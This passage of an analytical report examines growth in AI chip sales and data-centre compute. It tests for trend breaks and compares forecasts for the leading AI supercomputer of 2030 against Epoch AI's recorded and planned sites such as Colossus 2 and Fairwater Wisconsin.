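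Delays between sale and use add another uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million were operating if it takes two.

As with opening dates, a constant delay has little effect on the growth rate, but the delay may have changed. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by late 2025. If the industry-wide delay fell from one quarter at the end of 2024 to zero a year later, operating capacity would have grown about 4.0-fold in 2025, compared with 3.2-fold under a constant one-quarter delay (both calculated here). CoreWeave is only one company, so the true effect was probably smaller.

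### Testing for a break in the trend

A single growth rate is a poor summary if the pace changed partway through. The simplest test adds a bend to the line at a chosen date τ:

ln(sales) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The growth factor is e^b before τ and e^(b + c) after it. If c is clearly different from zero, the growth rate changed. If the growth factor falls from 6 to 2.5 a year, c is about −0.88. New chips can also cause a one-time rise in sales without changing later growth, so a careful analyst tests for a jump in the level as well as a change in the slope.

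The break date τ should come from an event outside the data, such as a chip launch. An analyst who tries every quarter and keeps the one with the sharpest bend will often find a break even in pure noise, so a break found this way needs a stricter test. Neighbouring quarters also aren't independent, because Epoch AI spreads each company's sales evenly over its reporting period to fit them into calendar quarters. This smooths the series and can make a trend look more certain than it is.

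Recent slowdowns are especially hard to detect. From January 2024 to September 2025, quarterly sales typically differed from a fitted trend by about 7 per cent. With that much noise, a growth rate of 2.5 could be estimated only to within a range of about 1.7 to 3.6 from four quarters of data, or 2.3 to 2.7 from eight (calculated here).

When buyers delay orders to wait for a new chip, the lull in sales can look like a break in the trend. If sales truly grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, but the last two of eight quarters are 20 per cent below trend, the fitted rate falls to 2.2 (calculated here) even though the long-run trend has not changed.

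Nvidia's sales have followed this pattern before. In Epoch AI's table, the computing power of the chips Nvidia sold rose only 8 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, just before H100 sales took off. The sixfold growth of 2023 therefore started from a low point. Computing power sold then grew at an annualised rate of 2.1 times between the first and third quarters of 2024, and 4.2 times over the next two quarters as the B200 arrived (calculated here). An analyst would have reported a slowdown using data up to September 2024 but a boom using data from then on. Growth over the whole period, from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, was 3.0 times.

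In 2026, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin chips, but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If that pace lasted a year, the computing power shipped per quarter would grow sixteenfold, but most of the doubling came from a 65 per cent rise in the number of chips, and the rest from a move to faster ones.

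Comparing the same stage of successive chip generations, such as the first full year of B200 sales with the first full year of Rubin sales, would remove much of this effect. Spending offers an earlier check because it doesn't jump when chips become faster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies' capital spending grows by about 70 per cent a year and computing power per dollar by about 30 per cent. Together these imply that new capacity grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year (calculated here), a little below the measured 2.5. The spending figure includes buildings and other equipment, so the difference is too small to show whether chip sales have slowed.

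## What each choice does to a forecast for 2030

Pilz and colleagues predict that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Their method gives a quarter of that speed if it uses the record-holder growth rate of 1.9-fold a year, and almost five times that speed if it uses the company growth rate in Max OP/s. By late 2026 the largest AI data centre was about 40 per cent ahead of the trend of 2.54-fold growth a year, but this is a weak test of the forecast.

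### The published forecast

The method starts from Colossus in March 2025 and multiplies by a fixed factor for each year:

forecast = starting value × r^T

Here r is the yearly growth factor and T is the number of years. Pilz and colleagues apply the formula separately to speed, chips, cost and power, using the growth rates for all leading systems ranked by 16-bit speed.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | Forecast for June 2030 |
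|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.54 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Number of chips | 200,000 | 1.60 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.92 | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 1.95 | 9 GW |

June 2030 is five and a quarter years after March 2025, but the published speeds and chip counts match five years of growth. Including the extra three months would raise the speed to 2.6 × 10^22 (calculated here). For comparability with the published figures, the calculations below use five years unless they give another date.

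Pilz and colleagues think the industry could supply the chips and the money. They consider power the main obstacle, because 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site needs that much.

### Other growth rates

The next table repeats the forecast for speed with other rates from the earlier sections. The results are this report's own arithmetic.

| Measure and systems | Growth per year | Starting speed | Speed after five years |
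|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, Summit to Colossus | 1.9 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 16-bit, all leading, low end of interval | 2.35 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit, all leading | 2.54 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit, company | 2.69 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit, all leading, high end of interval | 2.74 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Max OP/s, all leading | 2.55 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^22 |
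| Max OP/s, company | 3.00 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 9.7 × 10^22 |

If two forecasts start from the same value and grow at annual rates r₁ and r₂, the ratio between them after T years is (r₂ / r₁)^T. The confidence interval for the 16-bit rate extends only 8 per cent to either side of 2.54, but forecasts made with its endpoints are 32 per cent below and 46 per cent above the central one.

The highest forecast in the table is 4.6 times the central one of 2.1 × 10^22. That gap is the product of three factors:

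- 2.0 from the starting speed, because Max OP/s counts the same 200,000 chips at their 8-bit speed
- 1.33 from using company systems instead of all leading systems
- 1.73 from the faster growth of company systems in Max OP/s than in 16-bit speed

Counting in H100-equivalents removes the factor of 2.0, which is unrelated to growth, and gives forecasts of 21 million and 49 million.

The factor of 1.73 depends on future chips. If company systems kept growing by a factor of 2.69 a year in 16-bit speed and 3.00 a year in Max OP/s, a leading system in 2030 would run 8-bit arithmetic about 3.5 times as fast as 16-bit (calculated here). The ratio is 2 on the H100, B200 and B300, and 4.4 on Rubin. Both trends could therefore continue, but only because Nvidia changed the ratio again, which nothing in the data up to March 2025 showed it would do.

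### The starting system

The forecast applies the top ten's growth rate to the speed of a record holder. That works only if the record holder in 2030 is as far above the trend line as Colossus was in 2025. Between Summit and Colossus, that distance shrank by a factor of 5.5, so the record grew only 1.9-fold a year.

Pilz and colleagues list the leading system for each year, so we can check what the same method would have predicted from earlier starting points. The last column, calculated for this report, applies growth of 2.54 times a year up to June 2030.

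| Start | Leading system | 16-bit FLOP/s | Forecast for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | 3.5 × 10^18 | 9.8 × 10^22 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 2.4 × 10^19 | 6.5 × 10^21 |
| March 2025 | Colossus | 2.0 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^22 |

The highest forecast is 15 times the lowest, although all four use the same growth rate. Moving the start from June 2024 to March 2025 quadruples the result, because Colossus was eight times as fast as Meta's system, while nine months of growth at the trend rate would only have doubled the speed.

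An error in the starting speed changes the forecast for every year by the same factor, while an error in the growth rate compounds. Over five years, a fourfold error in the starting speed changes the forecast about as much as using an annual growth factor of 1.9 instead of 2.54. A forecaster could avoid depending on one machine by starting from the trend line and stating separately how far above it the record holder is likely to be.

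### Chips, cost and power

The forecasts for resources change too. The table applies the published rates for five years from Colossus (calculated here).

| Source of the rates | Chips | Hardware cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading systems, 16-bit | 2.1 million | $180 billion | 8.5 GW |
| All leading systems, Max OP/s | 1.3 million | $120 billion | 5.4 GW |
| Company systems, 16-bit | 4.0 million | $260 billion | 14 GW |
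| Company systems, Max OP/s | 4.1 million | $250 billion | 14 GW |

The published 9 GW is slightly above the 8.5 GW in the first row, probably because Pilz and colleagues started from the unrounded 312 MW in one of their footnotes.

The first two rows differ only because ranking by Max OP/s puts different systems in the top ten. The choice between all leading systems and company systems affects the forecast much more. The company rates seem better suited to this forecast because Colossus belongs to a company and companies now build the largest systems. Pilz and colleagues note that these rates would give higher values.

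The higher forecast makes each requirement harder to meet. Pilz and colleagues estimate that chipmakers will produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so a system of 2 million chips would use 1 to 27 per cent of them. A system of 4.1 million would use 3 to 55 per cent (calculated here). At the researchers' figure of about $10 billion per gigawatt, buildings would add $140 billion to the cost of a 14 GW system, compared with $90 billion for 9 GW.

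### The record since March 2025

Epoch AI puts growth in the largest single data centre at 3.3-fold a year. In the June 2026 data behind that rate, the record rose from 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 to 760,000 in late May 2026, or 2.9-fold a year. Measured from the first phase of Colossus in September 2024, growth was 3.2-fold a year. If the record had followed the 2.54-fold trend from February 2025, it would have reached about 660,000 by late May 2026. The 2.9, 3.2 and 660,000 figures are our calculations.

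The 760,000 figure was for Prometheus, a Meta site in Ohio. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* had revised the site's May figure down to 419,000, which made the record for May about 690,000, at a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. In mid-June, Colossus 2 passed 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. An analyst using the revised data would have found the record 5 per cent above the 2.54-fold trend at the end of May and 60 per cent above it less than three weeks later.

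The next table gives the revised record. The last column shows the 2.54-fold trend starting from Colossus (calculated here). The final row comes from Epoch AI's latest figures, which date from about the start of December 2026.

| Date | Largest AI data centre | H100-equivalents | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 280,000 |
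| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 440,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 550,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 690,000 |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,060,000 |

Fitting a line to the revised record from August 2024 gives growth of about 3.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's 3.3. Using only the first and last rows of the table gives 3.1-fold a year. The 3.5 and 3.1 figures are this report's own calculations.

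Of the rates in the earlier forecasts, the company rate in Max OP/s, a factor of 3.00 a year, comes closest. Growth from Colossus at that rate would give 1.42 million in December 2026, compared with 1.17 million at the company rate in 16-bit speed and 630,000 at the record-holder rate of 1.9 (calculated here). This is not evidence for Max OP/s as a measure, because the record grew just as fast in 16-bit terms. Colossus and Colossus 2 both use chips that run 8-bit arithmetic at twice their 16-bit speed.

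The extra growth came from better chips. A stock-market filing by SpaceX, quoted by Epoch AI, implies that Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 chips in June 2026. Colossus had 200,000, so the number of chips grew 1.8-fold a year, the same as the trend for company systems. Speed per chip grew about 2.0-fold a year (calculated here), compared with 1.5-fold in the trend, because the owner moved from H100s and H200s to the next generation. That move happens once per generation, so the pace of these sixteen months probably overstates the long-run rate.

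Colossus 2 was also ahead of the published forecast for June 2026, which was 500,000 H100-equivalents, 300,000 chips and 600 MW for the leading system. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 MW for computing equipment alone. Its computing capacity already exceeded the one million H100-equivalents that Pilz and colleagues had forecast for June 2027.

### Why the later record is a weak test

The published trend describes systems in the top ten, while Epoch AI's series follows one record holder at a time. That series is also prone to overestimates, because a site that Epoch AI overestimates is more likely to appear as the leader than one it underestimates, as happened with Prometheus.

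The data are also uncertain. For sites near the record, Epoch AI expects its estimate of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. For Colossus 2 in December, that means 1.1 to 1.9 million. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates in 1,000 simulations, the middle 90 per cent of growth rates ran from 2.3 to 5.1. The lower end is below 2.54, so the series does not establish that growth has sped up. The series also covers little more than two years.

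Pilz and colleagues mostly counted chips that owners had announced. Epoch AI usually estimates a site's power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then converts that power into H100-equivalents based on the chips the owner is likely to have bought. It also defines a site more loosely than the campus rule does, because one data centre can include buildings up to about 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. Prometheus, for example, consists of tents, rented space and ordinary data-centre buildings across a whole business park.

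Even figures for current capacity may contain forecasts. Epoch AI's latest page lists Prometheus at 770,000 H100-equivalents, exactly the number Epoch projected in October for 30 November.

Power gives a separate check that doesn't depend on converting chips. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power in a single data centre had grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.9 to 2.7. That interval includes both of Pilz and colleagues' growth rates for 16-bit rankings, 1.95 for all leading systems and 2.16 for company systems. The estimate rests on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own previous record.

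### What the planned sites imply

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data centre to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to the 3.3-fold trend around the start of 2028, when two sites in Iowa and Louisiana were due to open. The table compares the June plans with Epoch AI's later estimates, including those in *AI data centers updates* and *Meta Hyperion*.

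| Site | Plan in June 2026 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million in July 2026 | 1.1 million in June 2026 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 in June 2026 | 818,000 in October 2026 |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million in October 2026 | 770,000 at the end of November 2026 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.5 million in November 2027 | 2.3 million when complete |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million at the end of 2028 |

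Colossus 2 has since grown by another third, shortening the pause, and in August Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.8 million H100-equivalents in February 2027. But the two sites that were expected to restore the trend are now planned to be smaller, and Hyperion has been delayed by almost a year. The best remaining candidate to restore the trend is a Microsoft site, which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects will have 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2028.

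Whether the site would keep up depends on which trend is used. By May 2028, the 2.54-fold trend from Colossus reaches 4.1 million, the company trend in Max OP/s reaches 7.0 million, and Epoch AI's 3.3-fold trend reaches about 8 million (calculated here). The site would be slightly ahead of the first trend and far behind the other two.

The number format matters again here because Epoch AI's unit uses 8-bit speed and some of the new sites will use Rubin chips. Epoch AI currently lists 196,800 Rubins and 202,000 B300s in the plan for Cedar Rapids, which make 2.25 million H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed but 1.3 million by 16-bit speed. If Rubins supplied all the planned additions at Fairwater Wisconsin, its 4.5 million H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed would be about 2.3 million by 16-bit speed, slightly more than half of what the 16-bit trend predicts. Compute would then have to grow 2.9-fold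 a year to reach the published forecast for June 2030, compared with 2.1-fold if the forecaster counted in 8 bits (all calculated here).

Epoch AI finds that the three record-size sites planned for 2028 would have only about half the power its 2.3-fold trend predicts. A line through the planned sites rises 1.5-fold a year, though Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. The sites do keep up with the older trend, from which Pilz and colleagues forecast 2 GW for June 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin would have 2.3 GW for computing equipment, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. From 2.7 GW, the record would have to grow 1.8-fold a year to reach 9 GW in June 2030. At 1.5-fold a year, it would reach about 6 GW (both calculated here).

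The list of planned sites becomes less informative towards 2030. The largest site Epoch AI lists for the end of 2029 is Hyperion, with 5.2 million H100-equivalents, while the 2.54-fold trend would reach about 19 million by then. But Epoch AI adds a site only after construction has begun, and it observes that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Construction of the data centre that holds the record in June 2030 may therefore not begin until the second half of 2028.
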